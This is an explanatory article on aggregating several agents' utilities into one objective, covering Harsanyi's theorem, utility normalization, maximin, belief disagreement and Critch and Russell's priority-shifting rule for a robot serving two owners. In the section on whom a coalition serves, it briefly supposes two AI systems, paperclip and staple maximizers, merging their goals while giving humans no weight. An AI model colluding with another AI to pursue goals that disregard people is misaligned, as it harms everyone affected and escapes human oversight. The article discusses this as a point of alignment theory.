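# Combining the utilities of several agents into a joint objective, and whether coalitions of agents can be aligned

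## What does it mean for several agents to share one objective?

Several agents with different goals can act through a single decision-maker. Two people may own one machine, two companies may merge, or one person may want both to lose weight and to eat cake. Anyone who designs or analyses such an arrangement needs a *joint objective*, a quantity built from the agents' goals that the decision-maker tries to maximize. Economists have studied how to build one since the mid-twentieth century, mostly for governments and societies. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the question because machines have begun to act for more than one person at a time. The agents whose goals enter the joint objective are its *members*, and members who act through a shared decision-maker, or under a binding agreement, form a *coalition*.

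*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), a paper on machines that serve several parties, asks how a household robot should compromise when the couple who bought it give conflicting commands. Such robots are close to the market. 1X (2026) announced in April that it had begun full-scale production of its humanoid home robot, NEO, in California and planned to ship the first units to customers that year. Suppose that Mira wants the robot to spend the evening cooking for guests, and Jon wants it to mend the fence before a storm. The robot has time for one job, or for half of each.

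The robot can't simply "do what they want" when its owners want different things for the evening. It could obey whoever spoke last, alternate evenings, obey whoever paid the larger share of the price, or do the job that matters more to the person who asked for it. The owners may well disagree about these rules too. The last rule also requires comparing how much the dinner matters to Mira with how much the fence matters to Jon, on a common scale. Members of a group also don't always have equal standing. In *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit considers assistive robots that must take account of both a caregiver, who knows how to carry out the task, and the person receiving care.

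Software assistants already face the same problem. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that developers train language models on conversations with one user role, so that an assistant serving a team receives everybody's messages as if from a single user, with the names attached as text. In one of their test cases a chief executive tells the assistant to halt the development of a new model, and an engineer asks it to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. They write the assistant's task as a formula. Among the actions that the rules on rank and confidentiality permit, it should choose the action *a* that maximises

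w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a),

where U₁(a) measures how well the action serves user 1, and w₁, a non-negative *weight*, is the priority of that user. This is an instruction that a machine can follow, but somebody has to supply the U's and the w's. Yang and colleagues fixed both by construction for their tests, so that the chief executive's instruction simply overrides the engineer's. Mira and Jon have no such table to consult.

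### Utility and expected utility

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. The numbers represent only the agent's preferences, so they need not measure pleasure. The preferences need not be selfish either. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners has a utility function that assigns a higher number to the gift.

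The numbers come from choices between *lotteries*, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This order alone doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. We can find out by offering the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varying the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok then gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. Both sets of numbers are equally good, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they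 are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

This does no harm while there is only one traveller. But a second traveller could have the same ranking and the same point of indifference, and so make the same choices between lotteries, even if one would be thrilled to go to Cardiff and the other sees it only as the least bad option. Their preferences alone therefore don't determine whether sending the first to Cardiff and the second to Bangkok produces more total utility than the reverse. This means that a weight in a joint objective has no meaning apart from the scale of the utilities it multiplies. Doubling all of Mira's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged, but it gives her twice the influence at the same weight. Whoever chooses the weights is therefore also deciding how much one person's gains count against another's.

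The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks that rain has a probability of 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry without an umbrella has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain, and leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes would keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella would give 4.4 and taking it only 4, so the best choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order.

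### The four axioms

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason to rank risky options by this sum. They derived the rule from four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between lotteries.

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if Mira likes cooking at least as much as mending the fence, and mending the fence at least as much as laundry, she likes cooking at least as much as laundry.
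- *Continuity*: if she ranks three options as best, middle and worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one. No outcome is so terrible that she would refuse every gamble containing a tiny chance of it.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third lottery into two options does not change which of them she prefers. If she prefers cooking to the fence, she also prefers "heads cooking, tails laundry" to "heads fence, tails laundry".

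An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Conversely, any agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. The agent need not calculate anything or have numbers in mind.

Philosophers dispute the axioms even for individuals. Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very different, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. A well-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which a person with circular preferences accepts a series of trades, each agreeable at the time, and ends up with the original possession and less money. A further question for groups is whether a coalition must satisfy the axioms because its members do. If it must, and one more condition holds, a theorem of the economist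 John Harsanyi implies a weighted sum like the one above. Some writers avoid that conclusion by rejecting independence for coalitions.

### Policies, and judging them in advance

A robot acts many times in an evening, so its owners need to choose a *policy*. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history of what the robot has observed and done. For example, part of a policy might be "If the doorbell rings while you are cooking, turn down the stove and answer it."

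The standard model of such repeated choice is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a score for the results. The agent sees the state at every step. For example, a robot vacuum might have exact readings of which rooms are dirty and how much charge it has left. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent receives only observations that depend on the state. A robot outside a closed bedroom door cannot see whether the baby is asleep, and silence makes this more likely but doesn't confirm it.

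Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, describe a shared machine by giving each of its *principals*, the members on whose behalf it acts, a separate POMDP. The principals agree on which actions the machine can take, which observations it can receive and how many steps there will be. They may differ on the possible states, the probabilities that link states, actions and observations, and the utility function. If Mira believes that the baby sleeps through vacuuming and Jon doesn't, they can expect different outcomes from the same policy. Each principal *j* therefore judges a policy π by E_j[U_j; π], which is j's expected utility under j's own beliefs. Utility depends on the whole sequence of states and need not be a sum of scores for each step, so an owner can care about whether the two of them took turns.

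The model makes the strong assumption that the principals know which policy they have chosen, know one another's beliefs, and have stopped revising their own beliefs in response. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. It rules out principals bluffing about what they believe.

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better for one member without being worse for another. In an example from the same paper, Alice and Bob are about to share a cake, and each gets utility 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Throwing the cake away is not Pareto optimal, because any division would make at least one of them better off and neither worse off. Giving all of it to Alice is Pareto optimal, however unfair, because any change would leave her worse off, so the criterion rules out waste but doesn't resolve the conflict over who gets the cake.

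It also matters when the members judge a policy. They can judge it *ex ante*, by each member's own expectations before anyone knows the outcome, or *ex post*, by what happened. Suppose that Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30 and toss a fair coin for it. Ex ante, the toss is worth 15 to each of them, and both would do better to cut the cake in half. Ex post, the winner would lose by switching to half, so there is no improvement that both would accept. People who bargain over a policy have to do so ex ante, and one of them may later regret the agreement.

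### Three situations with the same mathematics

Quite different situations can involve members, weights and a single policy. The couple's robot is an example of one machine acting for several principals. Critch also has larger cases in mind, such as companies that build a system together, or two nations, whether allies or adversaries, that consider deploying an extremely powerful one.

In a merger, the agents whose utilities are combined are the ones that would otherwise act separately. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to an internet mailing list, starts from two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have managers who serve themselves. Dai suggested that two AI systems could avoid this second problem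 by building a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their utility functions, and handing over all their information and assets to it. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves could instead each agree to adopt the combined utility function.

The mathematics also applies to a single system described as a collection of *subagents*. Marvin Minsky described the human mind this way in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, and a company with rival departments can be described similarly. What we claim by calling a part of a system an agent depends on how we define the word. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call something an agent if it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. By that definition, a craving or a sales department may count as an agent for one purpose and not for another.

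These cases differ mostly in whether the agents or the whole existed first. Mira and Jon existed before the robot, and in the model it has no goals except those they give it. Two merging AIs also exist before their coalition, and they bring assets and a history to it. With subagents, the whole exists first and an observer divides it into parts, though another observer might divide it differently. The weights in such a system summarize how it behaves and are not the result of a negotiation.

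This gives each member the power to leave. If the couple cannot agree, each can buy a separate robot. As Critch points out, the two robots could then come into conflict, and between nations the result could be an arms race. A member's *disagreement point* is what they would get without an agreement, and a joint objective that offers them less will not attract them. Dai stressed that September in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that an AI can likewise refuse to merge, and will do so if it foresees its own goal losing out. Once it has handed over its assets, though, it no longer has the means to leave. A craving can never leave the person who has it, so an argument that rests on the members' consent has little force when the members are parts of one person.

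Members can lie wherever they report on themselves. Jon, for example, can exaggerate how much the fence matters to him. Dai thought merging AIs had an advantage, because each only needs to check that the new AI will optimise the agreed function, and can do so while it is being built. This seemed much easier than checking what code an existing AI is running. But the check does not show whether the partner was honest about the utility function that went into the average. Among subagents, a department can pad its budget request, but it is hard to say what it would mean for hunger to lie.

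### Whom the coalition serves

An *aligned* system acts in line with the preferences or values of some person or group, but people discussing coalitions often don't specify whose. Korinek and Balwit distinguish two meanings. An AI system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever the effects on others. Social alignment takes into account the welfare of everybody affected. In one of their examples, direct alignment fails because a developer wants an unbiased program for screening job applicants but gets a biased one, since names and addresses in the data reveal race. Another developer builds a recommendation system that holds users' attention, learns that it is polarising them, and leaves it running. This is a failure of social alignment rather than direct alignment, because the system does what its operator wants.

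A coalition complicates direct alignment, because the operator is now several agents and there may be no goal that all of them hold. Whether the coalition serves its members depends on how well its policy does by each member's own utility function, while whether it serves people depends on how it treats everyone it affects. A robot that runs a floor polisher at midnight may suit both of its owners but wake the neighbours. In Dai's example, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into staples. Each needs at least 60% of the accessible universe, so they cannot both succeed, but both could accept a merger that gave each of them a roughly even chance. Neither utility function gives any weight to human beings, so the merger gives them none either. Conversely, a coalition of AI systems might serve people well because it served a member with a destructive goal poorly.

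Either question needs a target that is fixed before the outcomes are known. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, compares this with negligence law, which judges conduct by what a person could have known at the time. He imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If Transformers later did severe harm, a standard based only on outcomes would count that AI as misaligned, even though it had done what anyone could reasonably have asked at the time. He also doubts that human values can provide a fixed target, since they differ between people and change over time.

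Korinek and Balwit propose a social welfare function as the benchmark for social alignment. It combines the welfare of everyone affected into one measure, so it is also a joint objective, but for many more people, and it needs the same kind of exchange rates between people that Mira and Jon lack. Korinek and Balwit consider this ideal unattainable in practice and settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes but not others and so gives up completeness in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

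## When must a joint objective be a weighted sum of utilities?

Yang and colleagues defined their assistant's task as a weighted sum of the users' utilities. A designer could instead multiply the utilities together, or consider only the worst-off member, and it isn't obvious why addition should be preferred. Followers of the economist Vilfredo Pareto criticized the old practice of adding up people's satisfactions as if they could be measured and compared. Abram Bergson proposed letting social welfare be any function of economic conditions that fits one's ethical or political judgement. Harsanyi replied in 1955 with *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, in which he proved that a coalition must use a weighted sum of its members' utilities if it handles risk as von Neumann and Morgenstern described and respects its members' preferences where they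 agree.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns a fixed group of members who rank lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes. It has three conditions.

- Each member ranks the lotteries by expected utility. Call the utility function of member *i* Uᵢ.
- The coalition also ranks the lotteries by expected utility, using some utility function U of its own.
- If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the coalition. If some member also strictly prefers it, the coalition strictly prefers it too.

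The third condition is the Pareto condition, applied ex ante. Given all three, there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant c such that, for every outcome x,

U(x) = a₁U₁(x) + a₂U₂(x) + … + aₙUₙ(x) + c.

The constant does not affect any choice. The use of lotteries also assumes that the members and the coalition all assign the same probabilities to the outcomes. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), a machine learning paper, gives this as a caveat because the theorem fails when members have different beliefs.

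Weaker versions of the Pareto condition give weaker conclusions, which Pivato lists in order in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the coalition only has to be indifferent whenever all its members are, the formula still holds, but some weights may be negative, so the coalition could treat Jon's gains as losses. If it has to find one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does, the weights are at least zero. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Harsanyi used the indifference version in 1955 and suggested the strong version in a footnote.

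### How the proof works

If one lottery has an expected utility of 10 for Alice and another has 4, a fair coin toss between them has an expected utility of 7. The coalition's expected utility averages in the same way.

We can describe each lottery by the list of its expected utilities for the members, such as (10, 0) for a lottery worth 10 to Alice and nothing to Bob. If two lotteries have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so the coalition must be indifferent too. The coalition's utility therefore depends only on the list, and we can write it as a function f(u₁, …, uₙ).

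If we toss a fair coin between two lotteries, the new list lies halfway between the two old lists, and the coalition's utility lies halfway between its two old utilities. Other probabilities work the same way. So f can't curve between two lists, and with two members its graph is a plane. The formula for a plane is a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + c, which is Harsanyi's conclusion. Multiplying the utilities doesn't meet the halfway condition. The lists (10, 0) and (0, 8) both have the product 0, so the list halfway between them, (5, 4), should also have the product 0, but its product is 20.

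The weights are the slopes of the plane. If two lotteries differ only in Alice's expected utility and she prefers the first, the coalition must prefer it too. The coalition's gain is a₁ times hers, so a₁ is positive. Some coalitions have no such pair of lotteries. For example, if Alice and Bob have identical preferences, anything that helps one also helps the other, and only the total of their weights matters.

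Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use fruit to show where the addition comes from. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. We set the coalition's utility at 0 when both get coconuts and at 1 when both get bananas, and we want to know how good it is to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. Consider two gambles on a fair coin. In one, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent, so the coalition is too:

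½ U(apple, strawberry) + ½ · 0 = ½ U(apple, coconut) + ½ U(coconut, strawberry).

Doubling both sides shows that the value of serving both people equals the value of serving Ann alone plus the value of serving Bob alone. Unlike the argument from lists, this version assumes that we can combine any fruit for Ann with any fruit for Bob. Harsanyi's proof also needed such an assumption, which he did not state until 1992.

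A real coalition might respect unanimity only roughly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if the Pareto conditions fail by at most a fixed amount, the group's utility function is still within half that amount of some weighted sum.

### What the theorem leaves open

Suppose that Alice and Bob must choose one of three projects, with these utilities:

| Project | Alice | Bob | Sum | Sum after tripling Alice's numbers |
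|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Second | 6 | 5 | 11 | 23 |
| Third | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With equal weights, the second project wins with a total of 11. Tripling Alice's utilities to 30, 18 and 0 doesn't change her preferences, but the first project then wins by 30 to 23. With her original utilities, the second project wins when Alice's weight is between 0.5 and 1.25 times Bob's. Above that range the first project wins, and below it the third.

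Each of the three projects is Pareto optimal, and each is best for some choice of weights. The essay *A fungibility theorem* gives a general result that doesn't assume the coalition has a utility function. It assumes that the available policies form a convex set, which roughly means that the members can also randomise between any two of them. Every Pareto optimal policy then maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with non-negative weights, though other policies may tie with it. Harsanyi's conditions therefore hardly narrow down the Pareto optimal choices in a single decision, but they matter across decisions because the coalition has to keep the same weights from one lottery to the next.

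The theorem guarantees constant weights only while the members' preferences stay the same. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) points out that the weights can depend on what the members want. A planner could give almost no weight to anyone who shows "bad taste", or extra weight to a member whose preferences differ sharply from everybody else's.

### Attempts to find a common scale

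Alice's and Bob's choices don't determine how the units of their utilities compare, yet people often judge that something matters more to one person than to another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that John Broome thinks the theorem presupposes such judgements, while Richard Jeffrey thought we could derive them from a group ranking that we judge to be fair. Harsanyi himself thought that a rational and impartial person must act *as if* making such comparisons, even without enough facts to support them.

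One response is to rescale everyone's utilities by the same rule. The simplest rule assigns 0 to each member's worst outcome and 1 to their best. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived the sum of utilities on this scale from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice. In the example, Alice's numbers become 1, 0.6 and 0, and Bob's become 0, 0.625 and 1. The second project wins with a total of 1.225, against 1 for each of the others, and tripling Alice's original numbers no longer changes the result.

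The drawback is that the result depends on which options we include. Suppose we add a fourth project that gives Alice 0 and Bob −32. Neither of them wants it, but it stretches Bob's scale, so his scores for the original projects become 0.8, 0.925 and 1. The totals become 1.8, 1.525 and 1, and the first project wins.

If we scale each member's utility over the available options, dropping one option can change the ranking of the rest. Scaling over every conceivable option avoids this, but then preferences about things nobody can have affect the decision. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) shows that no rule that treats members alike and meets Harsanyi's conditions avoids both problems.

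Peitler and Schlag defend using preferences about unavailable options with an example they credit to Pearce. Four healthy kindergarten children can have 1,001 toys each if a fifth child dies, or 1,000 each if the fifth child is cured. If we scale utilities over these two options alone, each child's preference counts for exactly 1, and the sum favors the extra toys by four to one. If we also include possibilities in which each healthy child dies, one extra toy counts for very little, and the sum favors the cure. This seems a strong reason to prefer the wider scale, although someone must then decide which possibilities to include.

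Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, also prefer a wide scale. They show that any method of this kind that rescales separately for each decision can lead to choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. But they object to using the range, since it ignores everything between the best and worst options. For example, Alice might value five of ten options at 0 and five at 1, while Bob values one at 0, one at 1 and the other eight at 0.5. Both have the same range, but Alice has a full point at stake in 25 of the 45 possible pairs of options, and Bob in only one.

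They tentatively favour equalising the *variance*, the average squared distance of a member's utilities from their mean. Here that would multiply Bob's numbers by about 2.2 relative to Alice's. But variance depends on how much each option counts in the average. If somebody splits one project into five nearly identical versions, the variance changes, and so do the weights. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest counting each option in proportion to the probability the decision-maker gave it before seeing any evidence. For several people, that requires one set of initial probabilities for all of them.

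The rescaling might be a claim that Alice's best outcome is as good for her as Bob's is for him, but it is hard to believe that this holds for everyone. Or it might only be a way to give each of them an equal say, whatever the truth about their feelings. Mira and Jon could reasonably settle for an equal say, though they would still have a reason to misreport their preferences unless one of them is a dictator, as Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. The Nash product, a rule from bargaining theory that multiplies the members' gains, needs no common unit, because tripling Alice's gains triples every product and leaves their order unchanged.

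### Does the sum measure welfare?

Harsanyi thought he had justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark disagreed. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) recounts that Sen called the result "primarily a representation theorem". The numbers in the sum predict choices between lotteries, and Harsanyi had given no independent reason to think they measure how well people's lives go. Weymark added that even the linear form is a matter of convention. We could replace Alice's utilities with their squares, 100, 36 and 0, and keep the same order of projects. The coalition's formula would then contain the square root of her utility, and the formula for her ranking of lotteries would also have to change.

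Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and one with 0 have about 3.2. The sum of utilities favours the equal outcome, though total well-being is the same in both. A coalition that adds these utilities gives priority to people who are worse off, and so isn't utilitarian. The square root also makes each person cautious, so they prefer 5 units for certain to an even chance of 10 or nothing. The theorem therefore ties the group's attitude to inequality to its members' attitude to risk.

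One reply adds a premise, *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, that a prospect is better for a person exactly when it has higher expected well-being. Utility then increases linearly with well-being, and the objection no longer applies. But the premise implies that staking all your well-being on a fair double-or-nothing bet is no worse for you than keeping it, and Broome grants that this looks implausible at first.

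In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves doubts that "well-being" ever named a definite quantity that Harsanyi could have failed to measure. We know which of two cubic boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume. She argues that "well-being" was similarly vague before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise using choices under risk. She accepts a separate objection, that his theorem supports at most a *weighted* sum of well-being.

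Fleurbaey and Mongin keep an independent measure of welfare and try to connect it to Harsanyi's theorem. They imagine an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and they assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The observer's ranking of riskless outcomes can then be represented by two sums, one of welfare and one of utilities. If people's welfare can vary independently, the two sums can give the same ranking only if each person's utility is a straight-line function of their welfare. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the ranking extends in this way. No such extension exists if people are cautious about their own welfare, as in the square-root example, so Sen could reject the assumption.

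Much of this dispute does not need to be settled for a shared robot, because Mira and Jon want it to act on their preferences, and the theorem is about preferences. The objection matters once someone claims that the robot's total measures how much good it does them.

### The egalitarian rule

The egalitarian rule, or *maximin*, picks the option whose worst-off member has the highest utility. It picks the second of the three projects, where the lower utility is 5, because the others leave somebody with 0. Maximin requires us to say who is worse off, whereas a sum requires only that we compare the sizes of people's gains and losses. If we add 10 to all of Bob's utilities, his preferences don't change and the second project still has the highest sum, but maximin now picks the first, where both members have 10.

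It also breaks one of Harsanyi's conditions, and which one depends on how we apply it to lotteries. With the original numbers, a fair coin toss between the first and third projects gives Alice an expected utility of 5 and Bob 4. If we score the toss by the lower of these expectations, it scores 4, while each project alone scores 0. The coalition is then indifferent between the two projects but prefers a coin toss to either. This violates independence, although some philosophers think the coalition would be right to prefer the toss because it is fairer. If we instead use the worst-off member's utility after each result, the toss scores 0. The coalition would then choose a project worth 1 to each member over the toss, even though both members prefer the toss.

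## What if the members have different beliefs?

Harsanyi assumes that everybody assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. This is reasonable for a coin toss, but Mira may think the probability of a storm tonight is 20% while Jon thinks it is 70%. They can then disagree about the fence even if they care about it equally. If the coalition combines its members' beliefs into a joint belief and their utilities into a joint utility function, and then maximises expected utility, it generally can't respect every preference that its members share ex ante. A machine can still be Pareto optimal for members who disagree, but their weights then have to change as it observes the world.

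### Pooling beliefs and utilities separately

Economists usually study this problem in a framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. It covers events that have no agreed probability, such as tomorrow's weather. An agent that satisfies Savage's axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility, using a utility function and its own probability for every event.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all members hold, and always to reach a Pareto optimal decision. They proved that the group's beliefs must then be those of one member, a dictator. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, considered a coalition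 that satisfies Savage's axioms, as its members do. If the coalition only has to respect weak forms of unanimity, there is again a dictator. Under the strong Pareto condition, no solution exists. These results hold only if the members differ enough. According to Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, two members differ enough if their probabilities differ and their preferences between outcomes are neither identical nor exactly opposite.

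As before, Alice and Bob each get utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, but now nobody has seen the cake yet. Alice is 90% sure that it is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Suppose that the coalition maximises expected utility using its own probability *p* that the cake is red, and that its utility is 0 if nobody gets any cake. An argument like Harsanyi's shows that the coalition's expected utility must be a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own beliefs.

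If Alice's weight is *a*, then giving her the cake whatever its colour is worth 30*a* to the coalition. Suppose instead that she gets it if it is red, and nobody gets it if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this, so the weighted sum is 27*a*. But if the coalition uses its own probability *p* that the cake is red, it gets *p* × 30*a*. These agree only if *p* is 0.9 or *a* is zero. If we put Bob in Alice's place, he expects 0.1 × 30 = 3, so either *p* is 0.1 or Bob's weight is zero. The coalition can't have both probabilities, so one member must have no weight, and the other dictates both the belief and the utilities. The strong Pareto condition requires positive weights for both, so nothing satisfies it.

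The impossibility arises only when the members differ in both their beliefs and what they want. If Alice and Bob wanted the same things and disagreed only about the colour, the coalition could average their probabilities. If they differed only in what they wanted, it could use Harsanyi's weighted sum of their utilities.

Mongin also describes how to avoid this problem by letting the coalition's utilities depend on the state of the world. Alice's utility could have weight 0.9*a* if the cake is red and 0.1*a* if it is green, and Bob's the other way round. The coalition then respects every shared preference. But we can no longer say what it believes about the colour, since many combinations of probabilities and utilities would explain the same choices. Mongin thought this gave up too much of Savage's theory. Critch and Russell arrived at weights of the same form by asking how a machine should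 act over time.

### The cake bet

Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will look at the cake and then divide it. They could tell it to cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each, or to give Alice everything if the cake is red and Bob everything if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from the second policy, and Bob expects the same, so both prefer it to sharing.

The policy is a bet on the colour. Neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour itself, and a robot that worked for only one of them could ignore it. Critch and Russell compare this with two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither needs the answer for anything else, but whoever holds the money needs it to know whom to pay. The bet beats an equal split only for someone who thinks their chance of winning is above 2/3. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, they would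 each expect 18 from the bet and would rather share.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum after looking at the cake can't carry out this bet. Let Alice's weight be *r* and Bob's 1 − *r*. Giving everything to Alice scores 30*r*, splitting the cake scores 20, and giving everything to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*). The colour doesn't appear in any of these scores. What the robot does depends on whether *r* is above or below 1/3 and 2/3:

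| Alice's weight *r* | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob everything | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Gives Bob everything or splits | 0 to 20 | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Gives Alice everything or splits | 20 to 30 | 0 to 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice everything | 30 | 0 |

When *r* is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two actions tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But each tie is between splitting the cake and giving it all to one particular person. To carry out the bet, the robot would need giving Alice everything and giving Bob everything to tie for the highest score. Those two actions have equal scores only when *r* is 1/2, and then each scores 15 while splitting scores 20. So under every fixed weight, at least one of the owners expects less than the 27 that the bet offers.

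### Deriving the rule for shifting weights

Critch and Russell derive a general rule from a few standard facts about convex sets and probability. They first assume that the robot can pick a policy at random before it acts and then follow that policy to the end.

In the cake example, there are three ways to divide a red cake and three ways to divide a green one, so there are nine policies without randomising. We can plot each policy as a point showing the utility Alice and Bob each expect from it. The bet is at (27, 27) and the equal split is at (20, 20). Giving Alice all of a red cake and half of a green one is at (29, 18), and the mirror-image policy, which favours Bob, is at (18, 29). Randomising between policies makes the points between them achievable too, so the achievable points form a convex polygon. The Pareto optimal policies lie along its upper right edge.

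As before, every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of expected utilities,

w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π],

where E₁ is an expectation under Alice's beliefs and E₂ one under Bob's. Conversely, if both weights are positive, any policy that maximises the sum is Pareto optimal. The bet is the best policy whenever Alice's weight is between 2/9 and 9/2 times Bob's. These weights are fixed, but they apply to what the members expect *before* anyone sees the cake. With equal weights, the sum of the expected utilities is 54 for the bet and 40 for the split. The robot in the table applied its weights after it had seen the colour, when Alice's and Bob's predictions no longer affected the scores.

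To work out what the robot should do at each moment, Critch and Russell combine the two members' decision problems into one imaginary problem. Before the robot starts, somebody tosses a biased coin and hides the result. With probability w₁, the world works as Alice believes it does and the robot's score is Alice's utility. With probability w₂, the world works as Bob believes and the score is Bob's utility. The robot's expected score in this *mixture POMDP* equals the weighted sum above. A policy is therefore Pareto optimal for Alice and Bob if it is the best policy for a single agent that faces the mixture (again with positive weights).

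A single agent in this position would use its observations to work out how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Alice's side after some observations is proportional to w₁ multiplied by the probability that Alice's beliefs gave to those observations. At each step, the robot should therefore choose the action *a* that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations so far | actions so far) × E₁[U₁ | history, *a*] + w₂ × P₂(observations so far | actions so far) × E₂[U₂ | history, *a*].

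P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob, given their beliefs, assign to what the robot has seen, given what it did. The expectations also depend on what the robot will do later, so finding the best policy requires working backwards from the last step. According to the theorem on *priority shifting*, a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it follows this rule for some starting weights, apart from possible ties when a weight is zero.

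Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 1/2 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets all of it. If the cake is green, the weights are reversed and Bob gets all of it, so the robot carries out the bet.

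The factors multiply over time. If the robot later has to divide another cake, and Alice and Bob each keep their original probabilities for its colour regardless of the first cake's colour, a second red cake brings the ratio to 81 to 1, while a green one brings it back to even. A member who assigned an event zero probability permanently loses all weight if it happens.

When the members have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so we can drop them from the formula without changing which action is best. This leaves Harsanyi's weighted sum with constant weights. Mira and Jon therefore need the new rule only when they make different predictions about what the robot will observe.

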